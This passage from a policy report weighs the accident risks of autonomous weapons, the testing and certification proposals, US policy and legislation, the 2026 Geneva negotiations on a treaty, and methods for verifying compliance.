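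Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who became known as the high-reliability school, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported that even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck could halt flight operations without asking a superior.

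The political scientist Scott Sagan set the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). UNIDIR reproduces his comparison, which includes these disagreements:

| Subject | High-reliability school | Perrow's school |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Good organisation and management can prevent them | Complex, tightly coupled systems will have them |
| Safety | It comes first | It competes with other goals |
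| Backups | They make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | They add complexity, hide problems and encourage risk-taking |
| Practice | Constant drills and simulations keep standards high | Nobody can rehearse what nobody has imagined |
| Learning | People learn from accidents and near misses | Denial and faulty reports get in the way |

Sagan tested the theories on the history of US nuclear weapons, including an incident during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and gave nuclear-armed fighters the signal to take off. Someone from the command post stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing the car's lights.

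Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. The other school can reply that no US nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. The dispute is hard to settle because a close call can count as evidence of danger or as evidence that the safeguards worked.

John Borrie of UNIDIR spoke about catastrophic accidents and human control of weapons in 2014, and UNIDIR applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons in its 2016 paper. The paper argues that a neural network is complex, because even the people running it do not fully understand what it has learned, and that it tends to be tightly coupled, because many applications depend on a single network. Military aims can also conflict with safety. A commander planning a surprise attack may value radio silence more than the ability to watch a weapon and shut it down. An aircraft carrier's safety culture depends on the people on deck,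 and nobody can play that role for a weapon that is out of contact.

UNIDIR's point about backups is the most awkward one for the idea of regaining control, because a supervising operator is a kind of backup. If commanders take more risks because an operator is watching, and the operator relaxes because the software is usually right, adding the operator improves safety less than it seems to. A safeguard can also interact with the rest of the system in ways nobody foresaw, as the standby rule for the Patriot launchers did before the second shootdown in 2003.

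But the theory fits some autonomous weapons much better than others, because engineers can choose how tightly coupled a weapon is. A drone that attacks every five seconds leaves no slack. The drone in the sample assurance case waits 60 seconds between attacks, which gives its operator time to notice a mistake and intervene. The theory would fit fifty such drones better if they shared software and responded to one another, even if each was slow.

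### Whether "inevitable" means "unacceptable"

An accident is inevitable in a weak sense if every mission carries some risk and the missions go on for long enough, but knowing this is of little use without knowing how soon the accident will happen and how bad it will be. A weapon that fails on average once in 1,000 missions has an even chance of failing within 693 missions, which would take about a week at 100 missions a day but almost seven centuries at one a year.

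Perrow sorted systems prone to such accidents into three groups, based on how much harm an accident could do and what people could use instead. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he thought their possible catastrophes outweighed any benefit. He would have kept shipping and genetic research under tighter restrictions, and he thought aviation and chemical plants needed only modest improvements.

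The same reasoning can be put into numbers for a weapon. Let *H* be the average number of wrongful deaths per mission that a government will tolerate, and *h* the number that one failure causes. The highest acceptable failure rate is then

*p* = *H*/*h*

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is no higher than *p*, testers need about 3/*p* trials without a failure. If one failure does harm *h* and the government tolerates an average harm of *H* per mission, that number is 3*h*/*H*. Suppose the government tolerates one wrongful death per 1,000 missions. If a failure of a small munition kills two people, the munition may fail once in 2,000 missions, and testers need about 6,000 trials without a failure. If a failure of a large bomber kills 200 people, the bomber may fail once in 200,000 missions, and testers need about 600,000. Halving the harm that one failure can do halves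 the number of trials, so limits on ammunition and on the number of attacks make a weapon both less dangerous and easier to justify.

International humanitarian law sets no such number, and governments rarely state one. An average also doesn't distinguish many small accidents from one large one, and the formula leaves out who bears the risk. Airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from the flight, but a family living under a drone's search area hasn't agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from it, which is a reason to demand more evidence from the army than from an airline. This reason is weaker when the weapon protects the people it endangers, as an air defence gun beside a city does.

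Inevitable accidents make autonomous weapons unacceptable only if the possible harm is very large or something safer would do the job. Armies that give up autonomous weapons will usually use piloted drones, artillery or soldiers instead, and these also kill the wrong people.

### Prohibition, certification or national review

Most proposals for dealing with this uncertainty call for some evidence, but they differ on who judges it and what should happen when it is missing.

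The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using any autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. Prohibition would be the default, so a commander who can't foresee a weapon's effects would not be allowed to launch it.

The ICRC also wants two rules that do not depend on evidence about a particular weapon. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which they would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk, and because it fears that police forces would acquire them. The second would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These objects remain military, whereas a bus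 that can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use when the weapon finds it.

These two rules would remove the need to define a civilian or a surrendering soldier in pixels, which nobody can do. They would not protect people close to a real tank, or the driver of a harvester that the network misclassifies as a tank. Soldiers who expect to face large numbers of enemy infantry and autonomous drones raise the harder objection that they would have to give up a weapon their enemy may keep.

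Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, wants the safeguards discussed in Geneva to become binding law. It told delegates in March that the section on reviews, testing and instruction should be the basis for legal rules, and noted that a treaty already requires reviews of new weapons. The coalition also wants a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019) that human control is a poor safeguard because people make so many mistakes under time pressure. She would instead have people certify a weapon before its use, through rigorous and objective tests showing that it performs better than people in similar circumstances.

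This approach accounts for the evidence about supervision. If operators often fail to notice a malfunction, a rule that relies on them can give false comfort, while a weapon that identifies targets better than a crew would save lives even without supervision. The approach also gives developers a definite standard. But without a reliable count of soldiers' mistakes, testers would have to run crews and software through the same staged situations, and the certificate would cover only those situations and that version of the software. A weapon can also make fewer mistakes than the average crew and still be able to make 300 at once, so a certificate based on averages would need a separate limit on damage potential.

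The United States, Russia and several other governments would rely mainly on existing law, with each state judging its own weapons. The Lieber Institute reports that in March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The delegation argued that existing law does not require stricter standards and that such standards could restrict legitimate military capabilities.

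At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate accepted that international humanitarian law applies in full and called human control important, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. India asked for more time and warned against stigmatising the technology. Turkey told the experts' group that the group's text should not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September.

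This position has a sensible basis, since the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon and a government's own reviewers can see classified test results that outsiders will not get. Its weakness is that the government that wants the weapon also decides whether the evidence is good enough.

### What a national legal review can catch

This position relies mainly on legal reviews. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would violate international law in some or all circumstances. Neither the United States nor Turkey has joined the protocol, although the Pentagon requires reviews under its own policy. The treaty does not require states to publish their findings, and few do.

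A lawyer reviewing a rifle needs to know what its bullets do to a body, but a lawyer reviewing a weapon with a learned recogniser needs to know what it will attack in a given place. That knowledge depends on the engineers' test data, so if the data omit harvesters, the review probably will too. A review can still identify a weapon that nobody could use lawfully. It can also restrict where units may use a weapon, for example only at sea, but someone then has to make sure that commanders know about the restriction and obey it.

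Updates also make assurance harder, because each retrained network may attack different objects. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva talks, asked states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. A lawyer could reasonably skip a change to the battery software and insist on reviewing a retrained network. But a little retraining can greatly change how the weapon responds to one type of vehicle, so engineers have to test the update before anyone can say whether the change was significant.

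### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The definition of an autonomous weapon at the start of this report comes from Directive 3000.09, a 2023 policy. The directive is one of the most detailed sets of rules that any government has published, and it covers to some degree all the conditions for regaining control.

A weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area they intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Engineers must protect the weapon against tampering and hacking.

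The directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and evidence that failures are unlikely and limited in their consequences. The standard of testing depends on how much harm an unintended engagement or a loss of control could do. The formula *H*/*h* is based on the same principle, but the directive gives no numbers.

The armed services must make sure that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomous functions can and can't do in realistic conditions. They must also periodically review the training and written procedures.

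The programme that wants the weapon has the burden of proof. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the approval when there is an urgent military need, and many needs will seem urgent in a long war.

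The requirements above come from the 2023 text and may have changed. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) treated that text as current policy in July, but the 90 days that June's presidential memorandum allowed for an update ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether a new version has come into force. Officials can rewrite a directive without asking Congress, which is the main reason some senators want to put its contents into law.

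### What Congress may add

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which includes a section on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority accepted language largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the section sets conditions for buying more of these weapons rather than stopping them.

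The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or end its operation, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The weapon would have to send its controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for verification, validation and testing. It would ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

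A duty to allow supervision and intervention, read literally, would rule out weapons such as the Harpy, which operators cannot contact after launch. Lawyers might instead accept a timer or a self-destruct device as a way of ending an attack. The difference matters because many of the drones that armies now want are meant to keep working when jamming has cut their link to operators.

The most useful new idea may be an incident repository, a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If one unit's drone turns towards a harvester and the operator stops it in time, other units could learn of the weakness before their next mission. Sagan's pessimists doubt that such learning will happen, since people who report mistakes risk punishment. An operator who remembers that an army board recommended a reprimand after the second Patriot shootdown may keep a near miss quiet. To encourage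 reporting, US civil aviation gives pilots who report their own errors some protection from penalties. Even with such protection, a repository can't record failures that nobody sees.

The section had apparently not become law by the start of December. After a committee drafts a bill, the full Senate must pass it and negotiate a final version with the House of Representatives, and either step may change or remove any provision. In a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon was still planning for the possibility that Congress would not pass legislation for the new drone command, which suggests that at least that part of the bill was undecided.

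The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, while the Senate draft would make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. The armed services carry out most of the trials themselves, and the office approves their plans and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. The cut would therefore reduce independent checking more than the number of flights. Reviewers with a third of the money could still read a summary of each test, but they would have less time to question gaps in the testing, such as a lack of flights in bad weather.

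The department is also building an organisation to buy and use these weapons faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The memo describes the mission as building uncrewed systems rapidly, cheaply and at scale. If Congress does not provide the legal authorities the planners want, the defence secretary can delegate existing ones.

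A single command could improve safety in some ways. The memo directs the services to create career fields for robotics, which might let operators stay in one job long enough to become good at it. Hawley found that the army did not allow its Patriot crews to do this. One headquarters could also collect all incident reports. But a commander whom the Pentagon judges by the number of drones fielded has little reason to wait for another 3,000 trials, and requiring that wait is part of an independent test office's purpose.

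### What changed in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts met there for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

The report includes the group's first agreed working definition. Before adoption, the chair recorded how delegates should read it. A weapon meets the definition if it can select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, whatever its designers intended. As in the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that attacks one particular formation chosen by people can fall outside the definition, but that exception doesn't cover a weapon that picks its own targets from a class of objects.

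The text became weaker on other points. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The table compares the December 2025 draft with delegates' and campaigners' reports of the adopted version.

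| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated effects | No use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | The prohibition apparently survived. The chair adds that people must be able to understand the anticipated effects in different circumstances |
| Timely deactivation | Operators can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself | Uncertain. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the cuts, but Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on control |
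| Testing | Testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations | Weaker or less specific. France lists the technical characteristics of tests among the missing elements |
| Operator training | Guidance, instructions and training for commanders and operators | Not among the cuts that Human Rights Watch lists |

The July 2026 draft added the words "predictable" and "reliable" to the passage on testing, which had contained neither in the December draft. The ICRC called the new requirements essential. By 3 September the drafters had weakened the reference to explainability, as Chile complained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. A day later they had removed all four terms.

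Delegates had a respectable reason to be cautious about words such as "predictable". In a United Nations transcript, Australia's delegate explains that the group had struggled with terms that have separate technical meanings. Even a landmine is predictable in one sense, so a treaty that required "predictable" weapons without defining the word could allow almost anything. But delegates could have supplied a definition. A requirement that people understand a weapon's effects doesn't specify how well they must understand them or who checks that they do.

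The drafters also removed a paragraph under which states would have refrained from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Cuba, Chile and New Zealand objected or expressed regret. Without that paragraph, the text concentrates on the moment of use, although the decisions that make a network's behavior foreseeable or a halt order possible are made years earlier.

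The wording on the human role changed less. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged delegates on 1 September to apply "human" to both nouns. After the adoption, the US delegate praised the agreed passages on "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" modifies only "judgment", so a government could argue that a timer or a preset boundary supplies the control.

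States have not yet agreed on reviews of modified weapons. France counts these reviews among the gaps, and the United States wants more time to discuss when and how states should carry them out. This may be the most important gap in the report for weapons with learned components.

### The decision of November 2026

The experts could only make recommendations. By September, 76 states wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, including 70 of the parties to the convention, a majority. The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva in November.

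Most delegations there initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen supported finishing within a year. Løvold describes how the proposal shrank during the last night, first to a mandate for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and then, around two in the morning, to one for an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions and restrictions.

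This left the content and legal force of the instrument undecided. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Either country can also block the next step.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s after it had produced only partial restrictions. The landmine treaty has more than 150 parties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. South Africa, India and South Korea warned in September against splitting the discussion between forums. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers could still restrain its members and make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not give soldiers in Ukraine any assurance about how the drones overhead will behave.

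### Whether one state could check another

If the talks produced a rule that every autonomous weapon must have foreseeable effects and respond to a halt order, governments would want to know whether their rivals were complying. But a rival would be very reluctant to share the code, the data and the list of weaknesses, since these show how to fool the weapon. In September, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data sets.

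Inspectors could check physical features such as the size of the warhead, the number of munitions, the range, and whether a drone has an antenna or a self-destruct device. Arms control inspections have protected similar secrets before. Under New START, a nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, US and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. But a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and an army can remove the approval step overnight with a software update.

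Records offer a partial way around this. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep sealed evidence of the human decision behind each attack. The method relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. A scheme of this kind could run as follows:

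1. After each mission, the weapon's computer calculates a hash of its software and its log.
2. The state deposits the hash with an international body, which learns nothing about the contents.
3. If an attack leads to an accusation, the state shows inspectors the log for that attack alone.
4. The inspectors calculate the hash again. If it matches the deposited one, nobody has altered the log since the deposit.

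This could help the government in the earlier example convince its rival that its drone's attack on a radar across the border was unintended. But a matching hash does not show that the log was accurate when the computer wrote it. The state can also refuse to disclose the log, or leave some weapons out of the scheme. A munition without a radio link cannot send back a log before it explodes.

Test results are harder to check. An international laboratory could run a rival's network on secret images inside a sealed computer and release only the score. Cryptography might make the laboratory unnecessary. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang et al., 2022) showed that the owner of an image classifier can prove what answer it gave without revealing its weights. Either method would establish only that some network passed the test. Inspectors would still have to confirm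 that the drones in the field carried the same network, for example by comparing hashes on randomly chosen drones, and few armies would allow that during a war. The two sides would also have to agree on which images make a fair test.

Most governments have proposed something much more modest. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to these weapons, which it called a confidence-building measure, and India suggested sharing best practices. Such exchanges could spread good methods, such as ways to stage failures for operators. But they can't expose a state that tests badly, because that state chooses what to disclose.

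Allies and customers have more leverage. A government buying drones can insist on running its own trials before it buys, and one whose pilots will fly near another country's air defences can ask for the test results first. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown could assess an ally's software criteria, while the investigators in Zaporizhzhia had only wreckage to examine.
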